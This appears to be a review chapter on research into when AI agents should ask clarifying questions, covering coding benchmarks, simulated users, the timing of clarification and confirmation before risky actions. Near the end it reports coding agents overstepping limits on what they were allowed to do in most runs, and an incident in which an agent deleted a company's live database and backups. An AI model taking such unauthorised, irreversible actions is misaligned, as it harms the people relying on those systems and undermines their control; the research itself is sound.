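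The study is the best evidence here that training with simulated users can help real ones. It did not measure how often the assistant asked unnecessary questions or failed to ask needed ones. Participants also had to continue for at least eight turns, so they could not show impatience by stopping early. They rated their own documents, so a higher rating might reflect a more enjoyable conversation as well as better writing.

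A later experiment makes ratings and saved time harder to interpret. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with assistants that either asked clarifying questions or did not. Some of the final recommendations broke an explicitly stated constraint. People felt better understood and more satisfied when the assistant had asked questions, but they spent less time checking its recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones.

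People whose assistant had asked questions were more likely to miss those errors when they concerned the part of the decision the questions had covered. Suppose a travel assistant had asked about hotels. Its user would be more likely to miss a mistake in the hotel booking than in the flight. Users can therefore be more satisfied and finish sooner while making worse decisions, so a study of a trained assistant also needs to count the mistakes its users accept.

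## Coding agents given incomplete bug reports

A coding agent can find many details missing from a bug report without asking, because it can read the same files as the user and run the program to watch it fail. But the files show only what the program does now. If the report leaves out what the program should do instead, or what the user saw on the screen, the agent has to ask or guess.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested which of these things agents do. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Human reviewers had judged each issue complete enough to solve, and each comes with tests that check the solution. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite every issue as a short summary that kept the general problem but left out the details needed to fix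 it.

### What asking recovered

The first experiment compared three settings. In one, the agent received the full issue and the developers' discussion of it. In another, it received only the summary and could not ask anything. In the third, it received the summary and could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o. The simulated user had the full issue, the discussion and a list of the files to change. If the answer wasn't in this material, the simulated user replied that it didn't have the information.

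In the third setting, agents had to ask the user questions, because they hardly ever did otherwise. The prompt told the agent that the user had some hidden details, that it should ask about them before exploring the code, and that it could contact the user at most three times. The experiment therefore measures how much asking helps, but not whether an agent would choose to ask.

All six models solved more issues when they asked questions than when they had only the summary, with gains of up to 74%, but none did as well as with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue performance, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages overstate the benefit of asking, because an agent that asked nothing would also score above zero.

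When they asked questions, Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku solved 26.8%. The rates for the two newest models are uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The text gives 46% for Qwen 3 Coder and 41.8% for Sonnet 4, but a table that divides the issues by the kind of information the agent obtained implies about 55% for Qwen and 62% for Sonnet 4.

Asking questions didn't reduce the number of steps the agents took. Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it asked and 65 when it didn't, while Qwen averaged about 65 either way. Asking helped only by producing better fixes, and it also took up the user's time.

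### When asking was optional

In the second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either a full issue or a summary and let it decide whether to ask questions. They used three prompts. In the neutral one, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise to go ahead. In the moderate one, they told it to check carefully for missing details first. In the strong one, they told it that success depended on having all the details and that even minor ambiguities could matter.

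In the table, over-asking is the share of full issues where the agent asked questions, and under-asking is the share of summaries where it asked none.

| Model | Neutral: accuracy | Over-asking | Under-asking | Strong: accuracy | Over-asking | Under-asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 8% | 44% | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 0% | 81% | 76% | 36% | 10% |
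| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 0% | 97% | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 31% | 51% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 46% | 57% | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Only Sonnet 4 improved on both counts when strongly encouraged to ask questions. Llama went from asking about half of the bug reports to asking about nearly all of them. DeepSeek asked less when the prompt encouraged it more, and nobody has explained why. Qwen never asked under any of the prompts. Even in the first experiment, the researchers had to add a separate phase in which Qwen could write only questions.

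Sonnet 3.5 did best with the moderate prompt, at 84% accuracy. It asked unnecessary questions on 24% of full issues and failed to ask on 9% of summaries. How useful this would be depends on how many issues are incomplete. If 10 out of 100 issues were incomplete, Sonnet 3.5 would ask about nine of them and also about 22 complete ones. Sonnet 4 with strong encouragement would ask about eight incomplete issues and only three complete ones.

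The task should have been easy because the summaries were short and vague, and GPT-4o had stripped out code and error messages. An agent could have done well by checking for these signs. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the summaries with incomplete issues written by real people and found that the real ones usually contain more technical detail. Sonnet 4's 89% may therefore overstate how well it would do on real bug reports, which may include a page of detail but omit one important fact. The researchers could not use real incomplete issues because nobody had written the complete versions that the simulated user would need.

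The scoring may also have been too strict in counting only questions asked in the first three turns, a limit chosen because agents that didn't ask early rarely asked later. An agent that spent longer reading the code before asking would presumably have counted as never asking, although the researchers recommend reading first.

### Inspect first, then ask

The recommendation comes from comparing the questions that agents asked when they had to. Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated how much information an agent had gained by converting its knowledge before and after the conversation into lists of numbers, P and Q, that represent the meaning of a text. The gain is the distance between them:

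gain = 1 − cos(P, Q)

Sonnet 4 asked 4.03 questions on average and gained 0.171 in information. Qwen asked about 50% more questions (6.02) but gained almost the same amount (0.179). Llama asked 2.61, many of them too general, and gained 0.101. The measure counts all information equally, including facts that don't help with the bug. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku gained almost the same amount (0.136 and 0.135), yet Sonnet 3.5 solved far more issues.

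The researchers attribute the Sonnet models' efficiency to exploring the repository first and asking only about what they couldn't find there. In one summary, a method failed on byte input while a similar method handled both bytes and text. Sonnet 4 asked which method failed and for an example of the input. The user named the method but had no specific example. For a different issue, DeepSeek asked about the purpose and current implementation of a component named in the summary, which it could have read in the code. Llama asked whether there were any known workarounds for that same issue, and the user had no information about any.

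They therefore advise agents to inspect the code and then ask about behaviour that a user can describe, such as what goes wrong and what should happen instead, rather than about file locations, which an agent can find for itself. Some agents did benefit from being told where to look. Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the issues for which it obtained file locations and 37.9% of the rest, but it obtained them for only about 45 issues, which may have been easier. Sonnet 4 seemed to gain much less. Qwen did slightly worse with the locations, often searching the code again for what the user had just told it.

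No experiment compared inspecting first with asking first using the same model. The prompt told every agent to ask first, but the Sonnet models explored the repository first. They are also better at programming than most of the others, which could explain both their exploration and their questions. Inspecting first is still sensible advice, because it requires nothing from the user.

Agents can also miss necessary information when they inspect the code. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared coding agents' work with a verified list of what they needed to establish before writing code. The agents were most reliable on the purpose and scope of a change and weaker on details of the code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, covered only 42.0% of the necessary information about code structure and 41.9% of that about the data's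 meaning.

A coding agent can also decide what to ask by running code. ClarifyGPT, a method that *CONTRA* (2026) uses for comparison, generates several programs from the same request, runs them on the same inputs, and bases its questions on differences in their behaviour. If one program ranked "our biggest customers" by revenue and another by number of orders, and their lists differed, it would be worth asking which ranking the user meant. But the programs may all share a wrong assumption, as the models compared in *CLAIM* can, and the method would then find nothing to ask.

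### Which missing details matter

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) followed up this work in *Asking What Matters*, where they measured the value of different kinds of information and trained a model to ask for the most valuable. They first read reviewers' notes on 112 badly incomplete issues and sorted the missing information into six categories: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, steps to reproduce the problem, and software versions or settings.

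They then had GPT-5 rewrite the SWE-bench Verified issues, removing one to three of these categories at a time. Across 700 rewritten issues, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. To estimate how much each category mattered, they fitted statistical models that predicted success from the categories an issue contained. They divided each prediction among the categories using Shapley values, which average a category's effect over different combinations of the others.

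Error information had the largest average effect (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098), while expected behaviour had a smaller effect (0.057). This qualifies the earlier advice to ask about intended behaviour. An error message may be more useful than a description of what should have happened, perhaps because it often gives the file and line where the program failed. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order could change with more data.

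The researchers also argue that people's most common omissions aren't the most damaging. They write that 65% of the incomplete issues lacked expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information, but their table reverses these figures. If the table is right, the most common omission is also the most damaging.

A question's usefulness also depends on whether the user can answer it. GPT-5 labelled a question answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could copy or observe, such as an error report, a version number or the output of a command. Unanswerable ones tended to be about the program's internal workings, such as the order in which its components run.

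### Training a model to choose its questions

The researchers built these findings into the reward for CLARITI, a small model (8 billion parameters) that only writes questions. A separate agent receives the answers and fixes the bug. CLARITI first learned to imitate 3,000 examples, then trained by reinforcement learning with this reward for each set of questions:

reward = ¼ (N + D + A + R)

N is the share of questions that the issue hasn't already answered. D is the share that differ from one another and from questions about other issues. A is the share that the user can answer, and R is the average importance of the categories the questions ask about. The program computes the scores in this order, and a set of questions that fails one stage gets no credit for the later ones. This stops the model from earning a high answerability score by asking about facts already in the issue.

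The reward has no explicit penalty for the number of questions. But all four scores are averages or shares, so adding a weak question usually lowers the reward, which probably helps keep the list short.

The test used 250 shortened issues. GPT-5 played the user, and the same agent fixed the bugs each time.

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – |
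| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI, imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the importance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| No questions, but the full issue | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI solved about three more issues than GPT-5, effectively a tie, but asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three-quarters of the difference between the shortened and full issues. About 26% of its questions were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. For a bug that put unexpected spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, what kind of spacing appeared in an intermediate file, which few users would know.

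The role of answerability is less clear than the ablations suggest. Removing the answerability reward nearly eliminated the benefit of asking, but the measured share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano's share was also 34%, and its questions still raised the success rate to 29.6%. Some other difference between the trained models must account for part of the drop. Even CLARITI's questions were mostly unanswerable by this measure, though a real user might know things that the written issue left out.

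CLARITI asks all its questions once, before any work begins, and the agent that fixes the bug does not help choose them. The experiment therefore tests the choice of questions, but not whether a coding agent would notice that it needed to ask.

### Paid freelance jobs

All these results come from SWE-bench Verified, a doubtful measure of newer models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models had been trained on its material. A model that remembers a fix doesn't need to ask about a missing detail, so contamination can make questions look less valuable than they are. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen solved an incomplete issue about two-digit years by correctly guessing what was wrong with the existing cut-off. The researchers think this could reflect strong knowledge of software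 standards, but such guesses may inflate Qwen's score when it can't ask questions.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this source by using 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each job had paid at least $4,000 in total. The agents have to build new software from an incomplete request, so they have more to find out than with a bug report. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, who has the complete requirements.

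The agent inspects the supplied files, questions the client for as long as it chooses, and then writes the software without further contact. Two models did worse when they could also ask questions while coding. A job counts as successful only if the software passes every test. A separate copy of the agent, starting from the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wants. Its answers show whether the agent understood the requirements. Using a separate copy prevents these questions from giving hints to the one writing the software.

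The nine models tested include some of the newest available. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the jobs, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%, while GLM-5.3 Flash came last with 39%. Li and colleagues ran two of the models under three conditions to separate the difficulty of finding out the requirements from the difficulty of programming.

| Jobs completed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
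| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Questions to the client | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between the first and last rows for Luna and 52% for GLM. Still, when the agents chose to stop, the client had fully disclosed only 33.6% to 53.7% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. Some of the rest may have been partly disclosed or easy to infer from the files.

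Understanding the answers was a smaller problem. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents later described it incorrectly 2.8% to 6.4% of the time and incompletely 2.4% to 14.9% of the time. The agents' main weakness in these conversations was therefore stopping too soon. However, Luna and GLM still failed at least a quarter of the jobs when they had every requirement.

### How far to trust a simulated user

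SWE-Clar's disclosure figures depend on how its client behaves. The client is instructed to answer focused questions fully but not to volunteer unrelated requirements. If an agent asks for the whole specification at once, the client must ask which part the agent wants to discuss. A real client might send the document, or mention an important rule while answering a question about something else.

In other ways, simulated users are too helpful, as they were in the training studies. The user in Ambig-SWE had a list of the files to change, which someone reporting a bug would seldom know. Such a user makes asking questions look more useful than it would be with a busy person who has forgotten the details.

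Simulated users also make mistakes. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them and requested changes to 561 of 4,418. About 300 of those 561 were factually wrong. Most studies with simulated users have no such check, so some of their agents may have failed because they acted on a wrong answer.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, tried to make the simulated user more realistic. They modelled it on a kind of developer that is common in records of real coding sessions. This developer sends short, critical messages and adds requirements after seeing the work. The simulated user can inspect the agent's files before replying. Across 75 tasks, the best models solved about half when given full instructions at the start, but only about a quarter when working with this user.

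The user's manner explains only part of the drop. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 25.3% and 22.7% of the tasks with the critical user, and each solved 29.3% with a neutral user who gave the requirements more readily. When GPT-5.5 replaced Opus 4.7 as the model playing the critical user, Opus 4.8's score rose from 22.7% to 30.7%. The choice of model to simulate the user can affect the result as much as the personality it is given.

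Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label the causes of the failures. Programming errors and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, while misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%. Another 12% were for cases where the user never mentioned a necessary requirement, so the agent may not have been at fault.

Only studies with people can show which kind of simulated user behaves more like a real one, and they are harder to run on this scale. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, for example, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues observed 19 developers working with an agent on 33 open issues.

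### Do agents still fail to ask?

The models in Ambig-SWE date from 2024 and 2025, and today's agents are much better at programming. SWE-Clar shows that the newest agents can hold a useful conversation with a client when instructed to. It can't show whether they would start one on their own, because every agent was told to ask about missing requirements.

Some evidence suggests that agents without such instructions still tend to guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on incomplete instructions, using Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode. The agents usually acted on a guess, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs they overstepped at least one limit on what they should have done. The failure to ask seems to have persisted at least into mid-2026. Repeating Ambig-SWE's neutral-prompt test with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, on issues they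 hadn't seen in training, would show whether the newest models have changed.

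## When to ask during a long task

A coding agent can read the repository before asking its first question, but eventually it has to start changing files. On a long task, it must repeatedly decide whether to ask, keep reading, or act. An agent told to "delete the old backups" may learn only after listing the files that two different programs made them, and that it needs to ask which ones the manager meant. If it guesses and continues, later steps depend on the guess, so an answer becomes less useful the longer it takes to arrive.

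### Removing a detail and running the task

In February 2026, Scale AI released *LHAW*, a way to find out which missing details matter. The researchers made 285 incomplete tasks from 188 complete ones in three collections: MCP-Atlas (jobs that use a range of connected software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software company) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs).

A language model first marks the details that could be removed and sorts them into four kinds. A goal is what the agent should produce, and a constraint is a rule or limit it should follow. An input is a source of data, such as a file, and context is background knowledge, such as what a company's jargon means. The model then scores each detail 0, 0.5 or 1 for how badly a wrong value would damage the result (criticality), and again for how easily an agent could work out the right value (guessability). It ranks the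 details by:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of the file the agent must create is critical and impossible to guess, so its priority is 1. The name of an input file is just as critical, but an agent might find it by listing the folder, so its priority is 0.5. For the published tasks, the program deleted one or two details at a time. The table paraphrases two of the examples.

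| Original instruction | Altered instruction | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use the attendance file and salary rates to calculate each employee's total earnings. Save a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". | Use the attendance file and salary rates. Save a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". | What to calculate |
| Make the header cells sky blue (#87CEEB) and centre all values horizontally. | Change the background colour of the header cells and make sure all values are in their cells. | The colour and the alignment |

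An agent could probably work out the missing calculation from the heading "Total Earnings", but it could not guess the exact shade of blue. To avoid relying on such judgements, the researchers ran agents on each altered task three times and sorted the omissions by what happened:

- An omission is outcome-critical if every run fails.
- It is divergent if some runs succeed but the runs end in different states.
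- It is benign if every run succeeds.

They discarded cases where the deletion produced a different but complete task. For example, removing the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a request an agent can carry out in full.

With only three runs, an agent that guesses correctly a third of the time will still fail all of them about 30% of the time, which makes the omission look outcome-critical. A benign omission may also be harmless only for one user. KnowNo's robot put the soda in the top drawer without asking, and the user did want it there. *LHAW* would call that omission benign if the robot chose the top drawer in every run, even though that choice would be wrong for a user who wanted the other drawer.

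Whether an omission is outcome-critical also depends on the agent. Without help, GPT-5.2 succeeded on none of the code repairs with an omission labeled outcome-critical, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 45%.

### What a simulated user restored

The researchers then gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, who had the original instruction and was told to supply only the deleted details. The prompt warned agents that the task might be missing critical information. Success means pass@3, the share of tasks an agent completes in at least one of three tries. The table shows results on MCP-Atlas, averaged across five models.

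| Type of omission | Full instruction | Detail missing, no user | Detail missing, user available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical (50 tasks) | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent (30 tasks) | 97% | 65% | 73% |
| Benign (20 tasks) | 97% | 94% | 94% |

The figure for outcome-critical omissions without a user is low largely because of how the researchers defined them. The last column is more informative, as it shows that access to a user recovered over half of the loss from outcome-critical omissions but did not help with benign ones. An agent that asks about every gap will therefore take up the user's time with some questions that don't improve the result.

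Recovery was weaker elsewhere. In TheAgentCompany, average success fell from 66% to 30% when details were missing and rose only to 37% when a user was available. On the code repairs, it fell from 91% to 73% and rose to 79% with a user.

Models differed in how much they asked. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of MCP-Atlas runs, compared with 50% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from having a user to ask, but Sonnet asked fewer than half as many questions. Frequent questions helped on the code repairs, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. The other three models tested on the repairs asked in at most 12% of runs and gained no more than 4 points.

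Another model judged the runs in which agents asked at least one question. The most common fault was a badly formed question, usually several questions in one message. This occurred in 45% of these runs for Gemini 3 Flash and 97% for GPT-5.2. In 35% to 47% of runs, depending on the model, the agent asked about the wrong thing or missed a critical detail. Agents asked too little in about a quarter of these runs, and in about half of those that failed. The judge found bad timing in at most 4% of these runs, but it did not examine runs where the agent never asked.

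### Supplying the answer at different moments

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of timing itself. The researchers used 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW* and did not let the agents ask questions. Instead, they sent the missing detail at a chosen moment, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

The researchers first measured how many actions each model took with the full instruction. They then sent the message 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through that number of actions, which in a 20-action task is action 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18. For comparison, they ran every task with the full instruction from the start and with the detail missing throughout. GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted tasks from all three collections, and DeepSeek V3.2 only from MCP-Atlas. With three tries in each condition,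 there were just over 6,000 runs.

The table shows pass@3 as a proportion. The number in brackets counts combinations of a task and a model.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
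| TheAgentCompany, goal (65) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input (50) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

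Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying a goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the run, while clarifying an input stays useful until about halfway. They also say that any clarification after the midpoint leads to worse results than no clarification.

The claim about goals is based mainly on MCP-Atlas. The success rate there fell from 0.78 to 0.50 when the clarification came at 30% instead of 10%, and by 70% it had fallen to the level without clarification. The first drop is large, but it is a difference of only five out of 18 combinations. On SWE-Bench Pro, clarifying the goal at 90% still gave a success rate of 0.71, well above the 0.46 without clarification. In TheAgentCompany, clarifying the goal didn't help at any point, perhaps because the agents rarely succeeded even with the full instruction.

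The contrast between goals and inputs is even weaker. On MCP-Atlas, supplying an input at 10% raised success by 13 points, but supplying it at 30% or 50% raised success by only 3 points, or about one combination in 28. By 30%, inputs and goals had both lost about three-quarters of their early benefit. On SWE-Bench Pro, the benefit of an input fell from 37 points at 10% to 12 at 90%, a steeper decline than for goals.

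Late clarification did worse than none in a few rows, most clearly for inputs on MCP-Atlas (0.25 against 0.33), but better than none at every point in all three SWE-Bench Pro rows. The researchers tested only for improvement, so they could not confirm harm. They found a reliable benefit only for outcome-critical goals and constraints, and only when clarification came no later than 30% of the way through the run. The data indicate that an early answer is usually worth more than a late one.

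It is also unclear how these percentages would apply to a run of several hundred actions. MCP-Atlas tasks took between 6 and 20 actions, so "10%" meant the first or second action. In a six-action task, the messages for 10% and 30% arrived at the same moment. In a 300-action run, 10% would be 30 actions, by which time the agent could have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

### Why a late answer might be worth less

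Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how much of the agent's work already depends on the missing detail. Let C(t) be the share of its actions up to time t that do. If those actions cannot be undone, the value V(t) of an answer at time t has a ceiling:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Suppose an answer at the start would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points. If half of the actions so far depend on a guess, the same answer can now raise it by at most 20.

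On this account, clarifying the goal should lose value quickly as a task proceeds, because the choice of what to produce affects nearly everything that follows. In one example, a task called for data in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis. The user wanted CSV, but the models defaulted to JSON. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

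Clarification about a missing input should lose value more slowly because the agent can search for the input itself. If the instruction mentions "the customer database" without naming a table, the agent can list the tables and look inside them. This takes extra steps, but the agent may find the right table without help.

A late answer might do harm if it reveals a constraint that existing work must be changed to meet. In another example, agents were halfway through a budget report when they learned that all figures should be in thousands. Converting the existing figures sometimes introduced rounding errors, which left the report worse than one that ignored the rule.

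The experiment supports only part of this explanation. The researchers did not measure C(t) directly, but calculated what share of an agent's actions before the message were absent from its run with the full instruction. In TheAgentCompany, this share rose from 0% when the message came at 10% to 21.7% when it came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. More work was therefore at risk when the message came later, but the figures are not broken down by kind of detail, so they are not evidence that agents commit to a goal faster than to an input. An extra action may also be useful, as when an agent inspects a table and learns that it is the wrong one.

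The assumption that actions cannot be undone holds for sending an email or permanently deleting a backup. It fits coding less well because an agent can usually rewrite code, which may be why late answers still helped on SWE-Bench Pro.

Models that could choose when to ask did not ask especially early. In 300 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues consider this timing too late for questions about goals, but they base that judgement on the MCP-Atlas curve. In TheAgentCompany, even an answer 10% of the way through made no difference to goal tasks. All three models now have newer successors.

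### Errors that spread through a search

In a long search, an agent may not notice a wrong guess because each later step still produces an answer. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark built around this problem. It has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, with a total of 463 ambiguous points.

One question begins with a game by the Chinese studio Pathea that "won an award". Two games fit that description, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, and the user means *Sandrock*. The agent then has to find the game that *Sandrock* follows, its publisher, an award-winning game from that publisher, and finally a date in that game's history. If the agent starts with *Portia*, it can still find a publisher and continue, and nothing in the search results will reveal the mistake.

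The agent works on each question in steps. At each step, it can search the web, ask a simulated user or submit an answer. If it asks about the right ambiguity, the user provides a clue, such as the name of the award.

The test measures how often agents take a wrong turn, but not how far they would continue afterwards, because the run ends as soon as an agent submits a wrong answer. Still, the risk of a wrong turn grows with each ambiguous point. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each of three such points would pass all three only 42% of the time.

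Without a hint about ambiguity, the best model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Even without the hint, the prompt included an instruction to ask if a search did not identify a single answer. With the hint, agents also read that the questions were often deliberately vague and that they should ask if they found two or more matching candidates.

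Across ten models, the hint raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. It improved agents' recognition of ambiguity more, raising their average F1 score from 45.3% to 64.9%. Gemini gained the most in accuracy, reaching 53.1%, but it scored 81.0% when the questions were not ambiguous. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse with the hint.

Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did, without the hint, at 146 ambiguous points that nine of the models all reached.

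| What the agent did | Average success at that point |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed after three searches or fewer | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

They suggest that an agent that keeps searching has often found several candidates but doesn't ask which is right. This is plausible, but the agents chose how long to search, and they probably searched longer at harder points. The 4.6-point gap between the two kinds of guessing therefore doesn't show that extra searching does harm. The advantage of asking is much larger, and it appeared in all nine models. Part of it comes from the design, because the researchers had prepared a clue to resolve each ambiguity.

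Agents recognised false statements in questions more easily than other problems. One question refers to the "Land of Hajimi", an invented nickname, so a search finds no such country. Another is about a city on a list of the top three beer festivals, and the city could be Munich if the list covers the world or Harbin if it covers only China. An agent that finds Munich first has a good match and no obvious reason to look for another list.

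### Asking everything at the start

If early answers are more useful, the simplest policy is to ask every question before starting work. This interrupts the user once instead of several times, but the agent can only ask about the gaps it has noticed by then.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested how many of a task's problems an agent can spot at the outset. Each task contains three to five gaps or contradictions that the agent has to resolve to succeed. In one database task, for example, it has to count "quick" pit stops without being told how quick a stop must be. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of these problems when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the description itself. Trinh and colleagues chose problems that emerge during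 the work, so the figure for ordinary requests is probably higher than 11%.

Some later questions also depend on earlier answers. In the Pathea example, the publisher has three award-winning games. The agent can't ask which one the user means until it has identified the publisher, which requires knowing which Pathea game the user meant. In DiscoBench, agents almost never asked before searching (at most seven of the 146 points for any model), so the 93.4% success rate is weak evidence of how well asking first works.

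An agent that asks early may also ask about benign omissions, such as a file name it would have found on opening the folder. But asking during the work has risks too. In SWE-Clar, two models did worse when they could also ask while coding.

None of these studies directly compared asking everything first with asking in stages. Their results favour clarifying the goal before producing anything, since an unclear goal is often apparent from the instruction and a wrong guess can affect all the later work. The agent can then inspect the files or search results and ask about any new ambiguity before relying on one interpretation. For example, the office manager's agent would ask whether "old" refers to age before listing the files. When it finds an unfamiliar set of backups, it would ask about them before deleting any.

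How often to interrupt still depends on the person. In one experiment, *LHAW* told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was a busy executive. The model asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. With the executive, its partial progress on the tasks improved about two-thirds as much, so many of the extra questions added little.

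## Confirming an interpretation before a risky action

An engineer tells an agent to "delete the test server". Her company has two. She set one up on Monday to try out a new website, and the billing team uses the other to check invoices before sending them. The agent decides she means the billing team's server because it is older, but it asks her before deleting anything. Whether this prevents the mistake depends on what it asks her to confirm.

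| What the agent checks | Example | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Its reading of the instruction | "You mean the billing team's test server?" | Which command it will run, and what else that will delete |
| An action | "Run delete-server srv-0417?" | Whether srv-0417 is the server she had in mind |
| Permission to do more than she asked | "Should I delete the server's backups too?" | Whether it has the right server |

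Suppose the agent asks only whether to run the command. The engineer has just requested a deletion and doesn't know the servers by number, so she says yes. The agent takes her answer as confirmation that srv-0417 is the right server, but she has agreed only to a deletion. The agent deletes the wrong server, and nobody notices until the billing team tries to check an invoice.

Naming the billing team would have exposed the mistake. But even after she confirms that the agent has the right server, it might run a command that deletes every machine in the same group. Permission is a separate matter, because an agent can understand an instruction correctly and still plan an action that the instruction doesn't cover.

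A bare "yes" was safer for Rosie's descendant because its instructor could see the glass it was asking about, while the engineer can see only what the agent writes.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of spoken-dialogue systems, such as telephone services for booking train tickets, faced a similar problem because speech recognition often made mistakes. They used two forms of confirmation. In explicit confirmation, the system states what it recognized and waits for an answer, as in "You want to go to Boston. Is that right?" In implicit confirmation, it includes what it recognized in the next question, as in "What time do you want to leave for Boston?"

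Implicit confirmation saves a turn when the system has understood correctly. But if it has made a mistake, a caller who wanted Austin has to notice and object, and the system may be set up to recognize only a time of day at that point. Explicit confirmation is therefore better when recognition is uncertain or the next step is hard to reverse, such as charging a card.

Implicit confirmation is only loosely a confirmation, since the system carries on unless somebody objects. An agent does much the same when it states an assumption as it works. If it wrote "Deleting the billing team's test server", the engineer would learn of the mistake too late to stop it. The agent could instead ask, "How long should I keep a backup of the billing team's server?" She has to read this question to answer it, and there is still time to prevent the deletion.

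### The wrong target, or too much

Evidence on coding agents suggests that such mistakes are common when nobody has to approve an action. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* introduces 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches and rolling back releases, based on documented incidents and the behaviour of real tools. It mentions a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which made software that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the company's live database and its backups.

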